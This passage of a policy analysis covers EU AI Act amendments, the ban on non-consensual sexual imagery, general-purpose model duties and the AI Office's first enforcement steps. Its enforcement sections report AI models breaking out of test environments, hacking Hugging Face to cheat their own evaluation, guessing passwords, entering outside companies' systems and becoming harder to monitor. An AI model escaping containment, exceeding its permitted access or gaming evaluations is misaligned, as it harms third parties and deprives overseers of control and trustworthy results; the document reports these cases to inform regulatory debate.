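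The critics described this change with varying accuracy. ECNL was right that the permission now covers all AI systems, but did not mention the conditions attached. BEUC was wrong to write in May of "uncontrolled processing", because Article 4a allows the processing only where it is strictly necessary and where other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. The company must restrict access to the data, keep it from other parties, delete it once the bias is corrected and record why it needed the data. For the newly included systems, the bias must also be likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to illegal discrimination. EDRi acknowledged most of these safeguards and objected mainly that the change would make the use of sensitive data routine, and that people could still be identified from pseudonymised data.

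BEUC had made a better criticism in February, when it pointed out that companies would judge for themselves whether they met the conditions. The final law does not require anyone to check this beforehand. BEUC also argued that companies could find bias without collecting sensitive data, but the study it cited is about algorithmic trading, which is very different from hiring or lending.

ECNL considered the Data Omnibus a bigger threat. Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal basis to use personal data. One basis is the person's consent, and another is the company's "legitimate interest", if the person's interests and rights do not outweigh it. The Commission wanted the law to state that companies can rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI. BEUC objected that companies could then train AI on consumers' data without asking them, and that consumers would find it harder to learn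 how companies used their data.

The Council adopted its position on 21 October 2026 and kept this idea. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that AI companies often rely on legitimate interest already, but that the legality of doing so is disputed. The change would settle that dispute in their favour. Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, warned in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence data ‘land grab’ looms amid proposed digital changes* (2026) that everything people have entered into digital systems "becomes fair game for AI corporations to use". His warning goes too far if companies must still weigh their interests against people's rights, but individuals can rarely see how a company has done this.

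The Commission also wanted to narrow the definition of personal data. ECNL feared that AI companies would then claim that their data was not personal and that they were therefore not profiling anyone, a claim they could also have used to escape duties under the AI Act. The Council decided to keep the existing definition, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

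None of this is law yet. Cornelißen reported that Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, after which it must negotiate with the Council. Ströbele Romero (2026) found in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that Parliament's political camps were still far apart in early October.

### The ban on sexual images made without consent

The AI Omnibus also added a protection. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. The ban covers systems built for this purpose and systems that can foreseeably produce such material because their makers have not taken reasonable precautions. Companies, public bodies and professionals are also banned from deliberately using AI to make such material, but this ban on use does not cover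 purely personal use. Parliament and the Council added the ban, which the Commission had not proposed, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) by the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas.

BEUC welcomed the ban as a response to the scandal over Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, which people had used to create thousands of sexualised images of women and children. In April it had warned that a badly drafted ban could make open-source models illegal. The final text partly addresses this concern because it requires only reasonable safeguards and takes into account how a developer releases its system.

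EDRi and its partners agreed that the harm was serious but objected that lawmakers had rushed the ban. They pointed out that Article 112 of the Act already provides for regular reviews of the banned practices. This is consistent with their view of the whole omnibus, which they condemned for changing the Act without proper scrutiny. But a review cannot itself ban anything. The Commission would still have had to propose a new law, and Parliament and the Council would have had to pass it, while the apps stayed on sale.

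AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus*, a shorter version of the joint analysis, also criticized the Act for still permitting emotion recognition on migrants and the export of European surveillance technology. Lawmakers had reopened the list of banned practices and could have added both, but by the critics' own argument, the omnibus would have been the wrong place to do so.

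## The AI safety case against pausing the rules for general-purpose models

The AI safety groups opposed suspending the duties for general-purpose models, and lawmakers never moved the duties' start date. Since then, these groups have argued mainly about enforcement.

### What Articles 53 and 55 require

Article 53 covers almost every provider of a general-purpose model. The provider must document how it built the model, give other companies the information they need to build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

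Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk when training took more than 10^25 computing operations, and the Commission can designate other models, as the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) explains. Providers must test these models, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, then assess and reduce the risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against attackers. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists risks including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, threats to fundamental rights and loss of human control over AI.

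Article 55 does not specify which tests to run or how much risk is acceptable. The Code of Practice supplies that detail in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Independent experts wrote it with the AI Office, using input from more than 1,000 participants. Providers that sign the Code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while others must show this another way.

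### The scientists' letter of June 2025

On 25 June 2025, eight days before the EU AI Champions published their letter, more than 40 academics and organisations wrote to von der Leyen with concerns about last-minute lobbying against the nearly finished Code. The signatories included the Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton and Daron Acemoglu, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, and the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP). CAIDP's *EU Faces High-Stakes Battle Over AI Code* reports their warning that the largest providers had "drastically scaled back transparency and the rigour of safety-testing" when releasing models.

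CADE's *European Commission faces pressure as deadline nears for AI Code of Practice* sets out three requests from the signatories. They wanted outside experts to test every model that might pose systemic risk, because a company rushing to release a model has an incentive to test it less rigorously. They wanted a way to update the Code regularly, and quickly in an emergency. They also asked the Commission to increase the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people and the whole office to 200.

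They estimated that most of the Code's obligations would affect only five to fifteen companies, and argued that weakening it would shift the compliance burden to start-ups and other small firms. This is plausible because a start-up that builds a medical chatbot on someone else's model cannot see how the developer trained it. If the developer has not tested the model properly, the start-up has to find the problems itself or pass them on to its customers.

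### The reply to the EU AI Champions

Laura Caroli, who had worked on the Act as an adviser in the European Parliament, and Risto Uuk, head of EU policy at the Future of Life Institute, gave the most direct answer to the companies on 10 July. In *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready* (2025), they first pointed out that the duties are in Articles 53 and 55, so the rules existed even though the Code was late.

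Companies had also known the date for more than a year. Only a handful of firms faced the strictest duties, and many of those had already published safety frameworks under commitments made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Even the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' association, had acknowledged that the Code largely matched good industry practice. A delay would therefore put companies that had prepared on time at a disadvantage to those that had waited.

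The companies' complaint was still reasonable. On 30 June, 33 European start-up founders and investors had written that "companies cannot comply with rules that don't yet exist in workable form". The Code had been due by May, but the Commission released it on 10 July, a few hours after Caroli and Uuk published their article and 23 days before the duties began. Caroli and Uuk were right that the duties were already law, but "assess and mitigate systemic risks" gives companies little guidance, which is why the Act provided for a Code. They also replied that model providers had helped to write the Code, attended workshops closed to everyone else and seen an overview of the final text on 3 July. This is a good answer to a large developer, but not to a small one that took no part in the drafting.

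A Code that was about two months late does not justify a two-year pause. The year without fines already gave companies more time than they had lost, and models already on the market had a two-year grace period (Technology's Legal Edge, *Latest wave of obligations under the EU AI Act take effect*, 2025). Most of the businesses behind the July letter also did not build general-purpose models.

The argument that a delay would disadvantage companies that had prepared is weaker, because this is true of any law, and Caroli and Uuk did not name a company that would have lost money. Their claim that the rules "reflect what many companies already do" is also hard to reconcile with the June signatories' warning that the largest providers were cutting back on testing. Both can be true if companies publish safety frameworks and then apply them less strictly. That would be a good reason to make the duties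 binding, but complying would then cost these companies more than Caroli and Uuk implied.

### A year of duties without penalties

The duties began on schedule on 2 August 2025. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral signed the Code. X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. Mistral's signature is the most telling, because its chief executive had signed the letter asking for a pause. Signing the Code does not guarantee compliance, but Mistral evidently did not find it unworkable.

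For the next twelve months the AI Office could talk to providers but not compel them. MLex, a regulatory news service, reported in July 2025 that the Commission planned to rely in the meantime on alerts from a panel of independent scientists. The Commission did not appoint the panel's 60 members until 1 June 2026, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), so nobody could send an alert for the first ten months. The Next Web reported that the Commission also spent months asking Anthropic for access to Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, before the company agreed in June 2026.

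With the timetable for model providers safe, the safety groups turned to how the Commission would use its powers. In April 2026 the Future of Life Institute (2026) commented on draft rules for enforcement procedures, supporting broad Commission access to models and making seven recommendations. The Commission adopted the rules on 20 July. They let its evaluators examine a model's source code where necessary, according to Sorainen's *European Legal Update* (2026).

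That month researchers and civil society groups wrote to von der Leyen and Virkkunen, asking the Commission to use its new powers "with confidence and resolve". The signatories included the AI researcher and Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, Russell and several members of the European Parliament, according to CERNAI, a research centre at the University of Pavia whose director also signed. The signatories argued that the rules would lose credibility if the Commission never imposed penalties. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months were "likely to set the tone for years".

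Touzet also wanted the AI Office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models because it was short of staff. A Commission official told Soares that the office had 145 staff, including 38 in the safety team and 34 in the compliance team. A year earlier, the scientists had asked for 200 staff, including 100 working on safety. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, subject to the 2027 budget. Even if all of them went to the safety team, it would have only 76 people.

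### The first enforcement steps

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to demand information and access to models, order a provider to reduce risks, restrict or recall a model, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover. The AI Office still treats technical discussions with companies as its "first tool of choice", according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

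By then it already had a serious case to look into. In July two OpenAI models had exploited a previously unknown software flaw to break out of a test environment, and had hacked into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that they did this to cheat on their own evaluation. An Anthropic model also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations that summer. In September Google disclosed that one of its Gemini models had entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test, according to Soares (2026) in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*.

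The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. On 11 September Regnier, the spokesperson who had ruled out a pause in 2025, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

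In October Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) revealed that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Virkkunen said the requests covered security, monitoring of how people use models, and external evaluation, which the June 2025 signatories had wanted to make compulsory. By late November, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission had gone back to both companies to ask how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

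These incidents are strong evidence that the safety duties address a real danger. If the companies had got their two-year pause, the duties would not begin until August 2027, and the Commission would have had no Article 55 obligations to ask OpenAI and Anthropic about. But the incidents do not show that the duties work, since the duties had applied for almost a year when OpenAI's models escaped, and OpenAI had signed the Code.

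The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and these models did their damage during tests. Lawyers told Euronews that this exemption could put the incidents beyond the Commission's reach. Virkkunen maintains that the Act is sufficient. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Uuk says that several members of the Parliament see gaps and want new rules on who pays when AI causes harm. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Axel Voss, a German conservative and an ally of von der Leyen, has said enforcement is "not on the level" he would like.

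The Future Society and two other AI safety organisations, CeSIA and Pour Demain, wrote to the EU's heads of government in November 2026, joined by Russell and two members of the Parliament. They asked the Commission to follow its requests with model evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also pointed out that the strictest duties depend on providers' own reports of their computing use and test results, which the EU has little capacity to check. BEUC and EDRi found a similar problem in the high-risk rules, where a company decides for itself whether its hiring tool is exempt.

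### Where safety and digital rights groups differ

The two groups of critics often worked together. The Future Society signed the July 2025 joint letter, published by EDRi, against reopening the Act, and CAIDP, which campaigns on rights and democracy, signed the scientists' letter. Both groups were also suspicious of industry's influence on the Code. Caroli and Uuk complained that model providers had private workshops while civil society did not, and cited a civil society coalition's concerns in support.

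They disagreed about which risks the Code should put first. In March, lawmakers who had negotiated the Act protested in the *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025) that the draft made it "entirely voluntary" for providers to assess various risks to fundamental rights and democracy. The following month, civil society participants in the drafting objected in 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025) that the draft required providers to address loss of control but not these risks, which they said could mislead providers about their duties. A safety researcher worried about a model escaping its developer would find that order sensible, but someone worried about discrimination would see a speculative danger placed ahead of a familiar one. In summer 2026 the Commission listed both kinds of risk among those that providers of the most capable models must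 address.

They also need different things from regulators. Touzet wants scarce staff to concentrate on a few developers, most of them American. The digital rights groups need well-funded authorities in every member state to check the systems that employers, banks and police forces use. The AI Omnibus mattered less to the safety groups because it delayed the duties for those high-risk systems but did not change the duties for models. This may explain why The Future Society did not sign the April 2026 call to reject the Omnibus, although the group has not said so.

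Some critics also doubted claims about how capable AI would soon become. In May 2025 von der Leyen had said that AI was expected to approach human reasoning "next year". That November, in a letter published by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, 73 scientists asked her to withdraw the statement, according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement*. They said she had relied on technology executives' marketing rather than scientific evidence. Kris Shrishak, a signatory who works at the council, warned in RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment* that such hype could lead the Commission to propose "harmful policies". The Commission replied that it was not predicting human-level AI, only saying that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested.

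The scientists were entitled to ask for better evidence, but von der Leyen's forecast was much closer to the truth than they believed. In 2026, AI agents escaped closed test environments and broke into real companies by exploiting flaws and guessing passwords. Anthropic reports that its AI now does a growing share of the company's development work.

People on both sides of this disagreement can oppose weakening the AI Act. Someone who thinks AI is overhyped can object to weakening the law for a boom that may not last, while someone who expects rapid progress can object because the risks are growing. After the incidents of summer 2026, some campaigners combined the two causes. WeMove Europe's *AI should serve us, not tech billionaires!* (2026), a petition to the EU institutions and governments, asks for stronger data protection and a temporary pause in developing dangerous AI until independent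 evaluators find it safe. By September, according to Soares, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also backed slowing down AI development.
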